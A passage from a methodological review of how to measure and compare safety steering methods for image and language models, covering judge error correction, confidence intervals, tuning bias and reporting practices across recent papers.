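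*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that $J$ is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two models. NudeNet would measure a true difference of 10 points as 5.7 points. Q16's $J$ for nudity was only about 0.05, so a method that cut the true rate from 50% to 10% would appear to cut it by only 2 points. The paper recommends choosing judges by $J$ because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how many of the test outputs were unsafe.

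That advice works less well when unsafe outputs are rare. NudeNet and the CLIP classifier in the same test have almost the same $J$ (0.57 and 0.56), but CLIP flags 44% of clothed images. If two methods have true unsafe rates of 5% and 2%, NudeNet flags about 3.1% and 1.4% of their images, while CLIP flags 46.3% and 44.7%. The gap is about the same size, but CLIP's rates have much more random variation, so measuring the gap with the same precision takes about eleven times as many images.

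### When the order reverses

Suppose NudeNet flags 8% of method A's images and 10% of method B's. Its sensitivity is 0.569 for B, as in the published test, but only a hypothetical 0.40 for A.

| Method | Flagged (%) | Sensitivity | True rate, own sensitivity (%) | "Corrected" rate, B's sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.40 (hypothetical) | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| B | 10 | 0.569 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

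B is safer, but A appears safer by 2 points. Using B's sensitivity for both methods keeps this wrong order and increases A's apparent lead to 3.5 points.

The order reverses if NudeNet's sensitivity on A's images is below about 0.45. NudeNet makes few false alarms, so the flagged rate is roughly the sensitivity times the true rate. A's flagged rate is 80% of B's, so A loses its lead if NudeNet's sensitivity on A's images is below about 80% of its sensitivity on B's. Larger leads are much harder to reverse. If NudeNet flagged only a quarter as many of A's images as B's, its sensitivity on A's images would have to fall to about a quarter of its sensitivity on B's.

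Steering could easily produce such a gap. It probably removes the most obvious nudity first and leaves more of the turned-away, cropped or partly covered figures that NudeNet may miss. Two methods, or two strengths of one method, can leave different mixtures of these images. The gap could be wider if one method steers with NudeNet itself.

Human labels for edited models suggest that gaps of this size do occur. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied erasure methods that seem to work until the image model starts from different random noise. They retrained four of the methods with extra weight on the starting noise that still led to nudity (the "+" rows below). Two detectors, NudeNet and Open-NSFW2, each scored 4,000 images per model from 200 prompts, and five people labelled 2,000 images per model from 100 prompts.

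| Model | NudeNet (%) | Open-NSFW2 (%) | People (%) | NudeNet's rate as a share of people's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 75 |
| UCE | 17.2 | 33.5 | 49.7 | 35 |
| ESD | 5.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 22 |
| RECELER | 6.3 | 17.3 | 33.0 | 19 |
| ESD+ | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 85 |
| EAP+ | 6.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 37 |
| RECELER+ | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.8 | 12 |

Both detectors make RECELER+ look much safer than EAP+, but people found slightly more nudity in images from RECELER+. NudeNet also flagged almost the same share of images from ESD+ and RECELER+, but people found nearly eight times as much nudity in those from RECELER+ as in those from ESD+. Correcting NudeNet's rates with the error rates from Liu and colleagues gives 4% for RECELER+ and 12% for EAP+, so RECELER+ still looks safer than EAP+.

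The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the people and the detectors saw images from different sets of prompts, and people may have used a broader definition of nudity. The reversal between EAP+ and RECELER+ is only 3 points in the human labels, so the choice of prompts could explain it. The difference between ESD+ and RECELER+ is much harder to explain by prompt choice, since both models had the same prompts within each column. NudeNet also guided the retraining, which may have taught RECELER+ to avoid what NudeNet detects, though ESD+ shows no sign of this. Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the human results closely match the automated ones. The results do match on their main claim, since retraining reduced nudity for all four methods under every judge, but not on every comparison between methods.

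### Two ways to use human labels

Researchers have to estimate a judge's errors from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses only the two error rates from this set, not the number of unsafe outputs people found in it.

PPI++, a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human count and uses the judge to adjust it:

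$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the calibration set that people labelled unsafe, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same set that the judge flagged, and $\hat p$ is the share it flagged among all the other outputs. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the calibration set but 10% of the rest. The calibration set then probably has a smaller share of unsafe outputs than the rest, so PPI++ raises the estimate above $\bar Y$. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge's flags give no information about the human labels, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is $\bar Y$.

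Rogan-Gladen has no such protection. Dividing by $J$ multiplies any random error in the flagged rate by $1/J$, and therefore multiplies its variance by $1/J^2$. With $n$ outputs that only the judge labelled, and $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe outputs in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

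The factor $1/J^2$ is about 3 for NudeNet and 100 for a judge with a $J$ of 0.1. Extra images shrink only the first term in the brackets, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

Here is what the formulas give for method B, with 5,000 unlabelled images and a random sample of labelled ones, treating every image as independent:

| Approach | 95% margin with 200 labels (points) | Labels needed for a margin of 3 points |
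|---|---|---|
| Human count alone | ±5.2 | 610 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.3 | 770 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 | 320 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring NudeNet. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when the correction beats a human count that uses the same number of labels. With NudeNet's error rates, the correction beats the human count only if the true unsafe rate is between about 4% and 21%, and even then it lowers the variance by at most 8%, however many unlabelled images there are. Lee and colleagues also tested seven language-model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

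Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the estimators in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, treating a random tenth as labelled. The 90% intervals for a win rate, which can only range from 0 to 1, were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using judges this weak seems to have added no precision, even with PPI++.

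One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that its calibration set can contain a different share of unsafe outputs from the set under test. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Half of the images in Liu and colleagues' test were nude, so a researcher could use that test for Rogan-Gladen but not for PPI++. A researcher could also use one labeled set of images to correct every method in a table, provided the judge's error rates are the same for each method.

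### One calibration set for two models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated comparisons between two models that share a calibration set. One model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge's $J$ was 0.3 for the weaker model. As the judge's $J$ for the stronger model rose, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction became more biased. By the time the two values of $J$ differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, stayed fairly accurate.

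Fiedler then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer without seeing the final choice. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an older model that people had already checked. These are the judges' values of $J$ for each model, followed by estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

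| Subject and judge | $J$, Gemma 3 | $J$, Qwen 2.5 | True lead | Raw judge | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

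In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 49 to 19 points behind, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the direction. The error came mainly from a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw comparison already wrongly favored Qwen. The shared correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's $J$ of 0.38, which made it almost three times as large.

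Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but left a wide Rogan-Gladen interval, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and three of its four intervals (one for each combination of two judges and two label budgets) lay entirely above the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma probably happened to do unusually well on those.

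On math, the two models were almost equally accurate. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the two values of $J$ were 0.64 and 0.67, a difference well within sampling error. Even so, the raw comparison and the shared correction both put Gemma 3 significantly behind. It is therefore necessary to check that the values of $J$ are similar before sharing a calibration set, but passing this check doesn't make a small difference in accuracy trustworthy.

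Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If researchers correct method A with error rates measured on method B, the bias in A's estimated rate is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1,A} - q_{1,B}) - (1-\theta_A)\,(q_{0,A}-q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

In the invented NudeNet example, this is 0.195 × (0.40 − 0.569)/0.567, or −5.8 points, which is the gap between A's true 19.5% and its "corrected" 13.7%. Differences in sensitivity matter most for exam accuracy, where $\theta$ is usually above one half, but differences in specificity can matter more for a well-steered model, where $\theta$ is small. Suppose 3% of a method's images are truly nude, and NudeNet's false-alarm rate rises from 0.24% to 2% because steering produces more people in swimwear. A correction that uses the old false-alarm rate would give 6% instead of 3%.

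The formula applies to any judge that gives yes-or-no labels, including an image detector. Fiedler measured the gaps in $J$ for language models judging exam answers, so it is an inference that $J$ varies as much between steering methods for image detectors. The counts from Komaei Koma and colleagues support that inference, but they come from edited models and mismatched prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides closer evidence for language-model safety. It found that the accuracy of safety judges changed with both the attack and the model under attack.

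### When to leave the raw rate alone

Correction can make a ranking less accurate even without a shared error. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate, using 100 random splits of Chatbot Arena votes into test and calibration sets, and counted how often each estimator recovered the full human ranking. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, correction raised the success rate from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tenth of the data used for calibration, the raw ranking was right in 86% of splits and the corrected one in only 46%. The noise from estimating GPT-4.1's error rates on so little data outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When 40% of the data was used for calibration, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits and the raw ranking in 61%.

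The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore adds little to a steering paper when the judge is accurate and there are few labels, or when $J$ is close to zero. Collecting labels for a correction may also not be worthwhile when one method's flagged rate is many times lower than another's, because only an equally large gap in sensitivity could reverse their order.

### How many labels, and for which outputs?

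The number of images researchers need to label depends on the difference they want to detect and how common unsafe images are. To tell a sensitivity of 0.40 from one of 0.57, they need about 65 truly unsafe images from each method. If 17% to 20% of a method's images are unsafe, they would find 65 by labeling roughly 350 random ones. If only 3% are unsafe, they would need to label more than 2,000.

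Estimating the unsafe rate directly takes fewer labels when that rate is low. If people find no unsafe images among 300 random ones, the true rate is probably below 1%, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Confirming a narrow lead takes many more. Showing that B, with a true rate of 17.2%, is safer than A, at 19.5%, would take about 1,500 labels for each method even with PPI++. Komaei Koma and colleagues collected 2,000 for each of ten models, so this is feasible. Without those labels, the sensible conclusion is that A and B are too close to rank.

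The labelled sample has to include images that the judge didn't flag. For method B, 98% of the flagged images would be nude, so checking only those would reveal few errors. The misses are among the other 90% of images, about one in twelve of which would be nude. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people check only the outputs that a first judge had flagged. That saves effort when false alarms are the main concern, but it can't show how many unsafe outputs the first judge missed.

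Each method being compared also needs its own labelled responses. For *SARSteer* (2025), which steers audio-language models towards refusal, people labelled 500 responses without knowing which came from steered models. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, giving a fairly high $J$ of 0.85. *SARSteer* argues that its attack success rates are therefore upper bounds and that it probably understates the benefit of steering. The first claim is reasonable for the pooled responses, but the second depends on the judge making similar errors with and without steering. Readers can't check this because the table combines the two conditions. Separate tables of 250 responses each would have allowed the check without extra labelling.

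A full sweep is too large to label this way. Ten methods at six strengths, with 350 labels per setting, would take 21,000 labels. It makes more sense to first label the points that decide the comparison, such as the two leading methods at the same utility budget, and then those methods' strongest settings, where the judge's errors are most likely to have changed. If $J$ at the strongest setting is close to its value at the weaker one, the same correction will probably work for the settings in between. Otherwise, each setting needs its own labels before the shape of the tradeoff curve can be trusted.

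## Is a difference between two methods real, or a product of noise, tuning or the test prompts?

Even with a perfect judge, unsafe rates would vary somewhat with new prompts or random seeds, so one method's small lead over another can be due to chance. Researchers may also have tuned their own method more than its rivals, or the lead may hold only on prompts like those in the test. Statistics can account for chance, but only once it is clear what the unsafe rate counts.

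### Counting images or counting prompts

Suppose each image a method generates has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. The chance that a prompt gives at least one unsafe image is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, in four tries and 65% in ten. Two papers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same method, if one counts unsafe images and the other counts prompts that give at least one unsafe image in ten tries.

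No formula converts between the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image, because images from the same prompt aren't independent. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with unsteered FLUX.1 Dev, and 24.7% of the images were unsafe. If the images had been independent, 94% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54% did. Some prompts often lead to unsafe images, while many produced none in ten tries.

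Whether a method seems to work can depend on the choice of unit. These are the unsafe rates, in percent, for two steering methods that use sparse autoencoders, one of which is SafeDIG, introduced by Xue and colleagues.

| Method | FLUX.1 Dev: images | FLUX.1 Dev: prompts | SD 3.5 Large: images | SD 3.5 Large: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.7 | 54.0 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| SAeUron | 21.0 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 84.1 |
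| SafeDIG | 11.5 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 55.4 |

SAeUron produces fewer unsafe images than the unsteered model, but more prompts produce at least one. It therefore helps people who generate one image per prompt, but not people who generate ten and look at them all. SafeDIG is better on both measures.

### The margin of error on one rate

If a judge finds 5 unsafe outputs among 100 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. This is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ and $n$ outputs is

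$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when the rate of unsafe outputs is near zero, as it is for good safety methods. If none of the 100 outputs is unsafe, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

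Both formulas assume independent outputs, so they give intervals that are too narrow when each prompt contributes several images. In the FLUX.1 Dev test, 46% of prompts gave no unsafe images, and on average 46% of the images from the remaining prompts were unsafe. That spread alone makes the true margin of error at least 1.7 times as wide as the formula gives for 47,030 independent images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate "clustered" standard errors, which account for this problem, for language-model evaluations. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that packages such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as standard errors that assume independence.

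Adding prompts helps more than adding images per prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over more answers per question reduces only the first kind. The same applies to images, so a researcher who can generate 1,000 images usually learns more from 1,000 prompts than from 100 prompts with ten images each.

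### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

A comparison is more precise when both methods get the same prompts. Suppose two methods each generate one image per prompt for the same 300 prompts. Method A gives 30 unsafe images and method B gives 45, a difference of 5 percentage points. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

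But suppose 25 of the prompts gave unsafe images with both methods, 5 only with A, and 20 only with B. The interval then shrinks to between 1.8 and 8.2 points, and A is probably safer. Prompts that are hard for both methods no longer add noise, because they don't affect the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that pairing can let us detect differences several times smaller.

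With several images per prompt, the easiest way to get a paired interval is the bootstrap:

1. Run both methods on the same prompts and, for image models, from the same starting noise.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all. Each drawn prompt brings all its outputs from both methods.
3. Compute the difference between the two unsafe rates.
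4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling individual images in step 2 would count ten images of one prompt as ten independent pieces of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids the same mistake with paraphrased questions by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

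Resampling whole prompts also accounts for noise from random seeds if each prompt has its own seeds. But a seed can have an effect of its own, as Komaei Koma and colleagues found for erasure methods, so if every prompt uses the same few seeds, the bootstrap should also draw seeds with replacement and apply each draw to all prompts.

The procedure also works for CLIP score and over-refusal. It works less well for FID, because repeated images in a resample raise FID, so the interval can lie above the original value.

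Even a careful interval usually leaves out some uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) included the choice of language-model judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of error. In the safety and ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Larger samples made the problem worse because they narrowed the interval without removing the error from the judge.

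### Uncertainty around a whole front

Error bars on single operating points don't show how far the whole Pareto front might move. Fonseca and Fleming (1996) solved this problem for optimisation algorithms that give a different front on every run, in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*. Their attainment function gives the share of runs in which the algorithm attained each possible goal. The 50% attainment surface is the boundary of the goals attained in at least half the runs, and it acts as a median front. The 25% and 75% surfaces show the spread around it.

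For steering, a goal is a pair of limits, such as "an unsafe rate of at most 10% and a CLIP score of at least 0.305". Bootstrap resamples can replace repeated runs if each resample uses the same drawn prompts for every strength. If 80% of resamples have at least one strength that meets both limits, the method's attainment for that goal is 0.8. The boundaries of the goals attained in at least 2.5% and at least 97.5% of resamples then give an uncertainty band.

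Fonseca and Fleming ran two algorithms 21 times each and tested for differences along the front. At 95% confidence, algorithm B was better at the extremes and worse in the middle. At 99%, its disadvantage in the middle was no longer significant. They noted that some differences could appear by chance because they made many tests along one front. They also noted that each surface describes one goal at a time. The probability that a whole front stays inside a 95% band is therefore lower than 95%.

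A single score such as hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, can have an error bar too, but it matters what the authors vary to get it. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, noticed that language models trained for safety lean towards refusal words even when the prompt is random text. They measured this tendency on 500 random prompts and subtracted it from the model's scores for the first 20 tokens of each answer. With 12 trained models forming each front, this is how hypervolume changed in three safety categories, with standard deviations over three random seeds:

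| Category | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.846 ± 0.000 | 0.931 ± 0.011 |
| Trade and compliance | 0.834 ± 0.000 | 1.007 ± 0.010 |
| Security threats | 0.929 ± 0.003 | 1.046 ± 0.011 |

The gains are many times larger than the standard deviations across seeds, so they don't depend on which random text the researchers used. But the seeds only repeated the correction on already trained models, so the standard deviations don't show how much the gains would vary with new training runs or other test prompts. The reference point is also unclear, because the one Tran and colleagues report, (11/12, 11/12) on scales from 0 to 1, can't produce areas this large.

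### Picking the best setting on the test prompts

When researchers test a method at several strengths and report the best result, that result tends to look better than it should, and its confidence interval doesn't account for this bias. Suppose a method has a true unsafe rate of 10% at each of ten strengths, and researchers test each strength on a different set of 100 images. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be 5.7% on average. With 1,000 images per strength, it will be about 8.5%. The bias is smaller when all strengths share the same prompts and seeds, because their errors are then correlated.

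The same bias affects Pareto fronts, since a setting that scores well by chance is more likely to look non-dominated. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids this bias.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, show how much difference this can make. They optimised a safety instruction that precedes the user's request to Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, so that it would have more influence on harmful requests and less on harmless ones. A weight sets the balance between the two aims, and they tried 16 values of it. They split 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into three equal groups, for optimising, selecting and testing. During each run they saved every version that beat the original instruction on both attack success and over-refusal on the selection prompts. They then retested these versions on the test prompts:

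| What the optimiser could change | Better on both, selection prompts | Still better on both, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, as embeddings | 11 | 10 |
| An added suffix of tokens | 11 | 10 |
| An added suffix of readable text | 65 | 31 |
| An added suffix of embeddings | 0 | – |

For two of the variants, 10 of 11 apparent improvements held up on the test prompts, which is good evidence that they weren't just luck. More than half of the apparent improvements from readable text disappeared, though without the test prompts it would have looked like the most productive approach.

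These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Many saved versions come from nearby steps of the same run, so 11 versions amount to far fewer than 11 independent successes. A version also counts as "still better" if its measured values are better, even if the difference isn't significant. The strongest version in the first row lowered attack success by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.7) and over-refusal by 4.0 points (1.1 to 7.0). Those intervals come from five sets of answers to the same test prompts, so they cover randomness in the answers but not the choice of prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, a change of 4 points is about four prompts.

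### Freezing the setting before the test

Raj applied the same separation to contrastive activation addition, and added a limit on lost capability. The study covers four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down, which gives 56 combinations. For each one, the procedure was:

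1. Build the steering vector from one part of the behavioural data.
2. Choose the layer where steering has the largest effect on a second part, the validation data.
3. Try up to four strengths in the chosen direction, plus zero. Keep those for which the loss on each of three benchmarks stays within the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Of these, choose the strength with the largest behavioural effect on the validation data, and freeze it.
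5. Test the frozen setting on new behavioural questions and new benchmark questions.

The budget applies to the lower end of a paired bootstrap interval, so a setting passes only if the data make a larger loss unlikely. Raj counts a setting as surviving if the new data confirm both that it changes the behaviour and that it stays within budget:

| Budget (points) | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Behaviour confirmed | Capability confirmed | Both confirmed | Joint survival (%) |
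|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 56 | – | – | 43 | 76.8 |

The behavioural effects hardly shrank on new questions. Across the 109 different settings, the average gain in the probability of the targeted answer was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the test data. Vectors in random directions had almost no effect, even when Raj scaled them to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vectors did. The effects are therefore very unlikely to come from lucky selection or general damage to the model.

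Capability was much less reliable under the 1-point budget, where 15 of the 24 settings that had passed on the selection questions failed on new ones. The survival percentages understate how strict this budget is because they exclude the 32 combinations for which no nonzero strength was chosen. Out of all 56 combinations, 16%, 71% and 77% survived.

Some of those failures may not reflect real damage. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, but helps as often as it hurts. With 1,500 questions, the lower end of a 95% interval is then about 1.1 points below the measured change, so this harmless setting would fail the 1-point budget on any one benchmark more than half the time, and it has to pass on three. It would almost always pass the 3-point budget. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect conservative bounds. Testing the 1-point budget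 properly would take several times as many questions.

A budget also limits losses only on the tests it includes. The 3-point budget included neither GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nor perplexity on Wikipedia text. With the settings frozen at that budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, but each combination was tested on only 64 questions, so the other 42 results are weak evidence that nothing was lost.

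### Equal tuning for the rivals

Held-out prompts remove luck from a comparison, but the comparison can still be unfair. If researchers try 50 settings of their own method and only one of a competing method, theirs may perform better on new prompts simply because the competing method wasn't tuned.

The comparison by Xue and colleagues may reflect poor adaptation or tuning of the competing methods. They adapted four such methods to FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, though none was designed for this type of model. On FLUX.1 Dev, three of the four produced unsafe images for more prompts than no steering did. SAFREE was also worse per image, with an unsafe rate of 30.1% against 24.7%, although it lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 45.7% to 36.8%. SAFREE may just transfer badly to FLUX.1 Dev, but a poor adaptation or setting would give the same result. When a safety method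 does worse than no steering, its settings need to be checked before anyone concludes that a new method is better.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tuned methods more evenly. They compared five ways of steering language models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and tried the same five strengths, from 0.5 to 4, for each method on validation data. They chose the strength with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

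Even testing every method at the same strengths can favour one of them, because the same number can mean different amounts of steering in different methods. If a method does best at the end of its range, authors should extend that range. Giving every method the same number of trials, validation prompts and goal is probably as close to equal effort as most papers can get. Authors also know their own method better, and no rule about the number of trials removes that advantage.

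### When the test prompts change

Held-out prompts usually come from the same collection as the tuning prompts, so they can show whether a result was luck, but not whether it carries over to different kinds of requests.

Goyal and Daumé tested both. They trained the steering to keep refusing harmful requests, then measured safety on new harmful requests in ordinary wording and on adversarial versions. The table gives the share of safe answers without steering, followed by the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points:

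| Model | Ordinary: no steering (%) | Ordinary: change | Adversarial: no steering (%) | Adversarial: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Steering mostly preserved safety on ordinary requests, although some methods made the two Llama models less safe by 7 to 10 points. Every method made every model less safe on adversarial requests. The larger figures in Goyal and Daumé's text, such as a 35–55% drop for Llama 3.1 8B, are each loss divided by the unsteered score. If the evaluation had used only ordinary requests, all five methods would have appeared to make Gemma safer.

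Their explanation is that adversarial wording makes the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations at one layer, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than plainly worded harmful requests did. Steering that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would then encourage it to answer the disguised ones too. This is plausible, but a plot of one layer is limited evidence. The adversarial test's 2,500 prompts also provide less information than 2,500 independent prompts would, because they combine 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial wordings. A bootstrap should resample both the requests and the wordings.

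The form of the test can also change the result. Raj chose settings using two-option questions, then applied the 3-point settings to free-form answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, with a language model scoring each behaviour from 0 to 4. Steering still moved sycophancy in both directions, with scores of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. A safety paper that tested refusal only with two-option questions could report an improvement that users would never see. Raj did not check the language model's scores against human ratings, so the small drop could be noise, but the scores show no sign of the intended increase.

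Authors could also tune the steering strength on adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé warn that the result might not carry over to new attacks, so the final test needs kinds of adversarial prompts that were not used for tuning.

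## What should a paper report so that others can compare its method?

Authors who sweep a method's strength and save the results already have most of what others need to compare it. Recent papers publish more of these results than a table with one row per method would, but each leaves out something different, so their results are hard to combine.

### What five recent papers report

Two of the five papers introduce steering methods for image models: safe text embedding guidance (STG), by Na and colleagues, and CRG, by Choi and colleagues. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* introduces DSAS, which adjusts the strength of another steering method for each token, so that it steers a language model most strongly where the model's text looks toxic. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) retrains an image model by rewarding it for images that match a safer version of each unsafe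 prompt. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests image models for safety, fine-tunes them on harmless data, and tests them again.

| Paper | Operating points | Judge | Human labels | Repetition | How the authors chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | Curves for STG and several rivals | NudeNet, four labels; GPT-4o for violence | None | Standard deviations over three seeds | Midpoint of the sweep, for COCO scores |
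| Choi and colleagues | Curves and raw points | NudeNet above 0.6; Q16 for violence | 30 people, artist style only | No intervals on unsafe rates | Negative-prompt words picked using two of the test sets |
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Curves, plus one shared utility budget | A toxicity classifier | None in the main text | Averages over four seeds | Lowest toxicity within the budget |
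| Kumar and colleagues | Curves over training steps | NudeNet above 0.6, counting body parts; Q16 | None in the main text | Single values in the main tables | Validation nudity rate |
| Alam and colleagues | One combined score per method | NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard | 250 images | Scores pool several seeds | Same sampling settings for every method |

Three of the papers plot tradeoff curves for their own method and rival methods. The curves from Choi and colleagues are the easiest to reuse because their appendix lists the numbers for ten settings of CRG and seven of DNG. Na and colleagues give COCO scores for only one STG setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they give results for three settings on each of four newer models. On FLUX, for example, the unsafe rate on violent prompts falls from 89% to 30% while the CLIP score (×100) falls from 32.67 to 32.00. They tested no rival methods on those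 models, so a reader can't tell whether that is a good tradeoff.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) uses a shared budget that allows perplexity to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%. The researchers seem to have picked the best settings using the same results they report. But adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons (three steering methods on three models), and lucky selection is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

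A paper should report its main results from a single version of its model. Kumar and colleagues' abstract reports that SafeDiffusion-R1 cuts nudity detections from 646 to 15 and inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07%, but no single version achieves both results. The version with 15 detections produces inappropriate images 33.43% of the time, and the version that lowers this rate to 18.07% has 31 detections. Both versions are still much safer than the original model.

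Choi and colleagues chose the words in their negative prompt by checking which ones best matched images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, then used both sets as tests. The choice of words matters, since giving the same words to SAFREE lowered attack success against it on P4D from 52.9% to 42.3%. Choi and colleagues also tried eight words suggested by the language model Grok. With those words, attack success on P4D was 5.3% for CRG and 24.5% for DNG, so CRG's lead there doesn't depend on the selected words. On MMA-Diffusion, CRG did worse with Grok's words (27.1%) than with the selected ones (16.4%).

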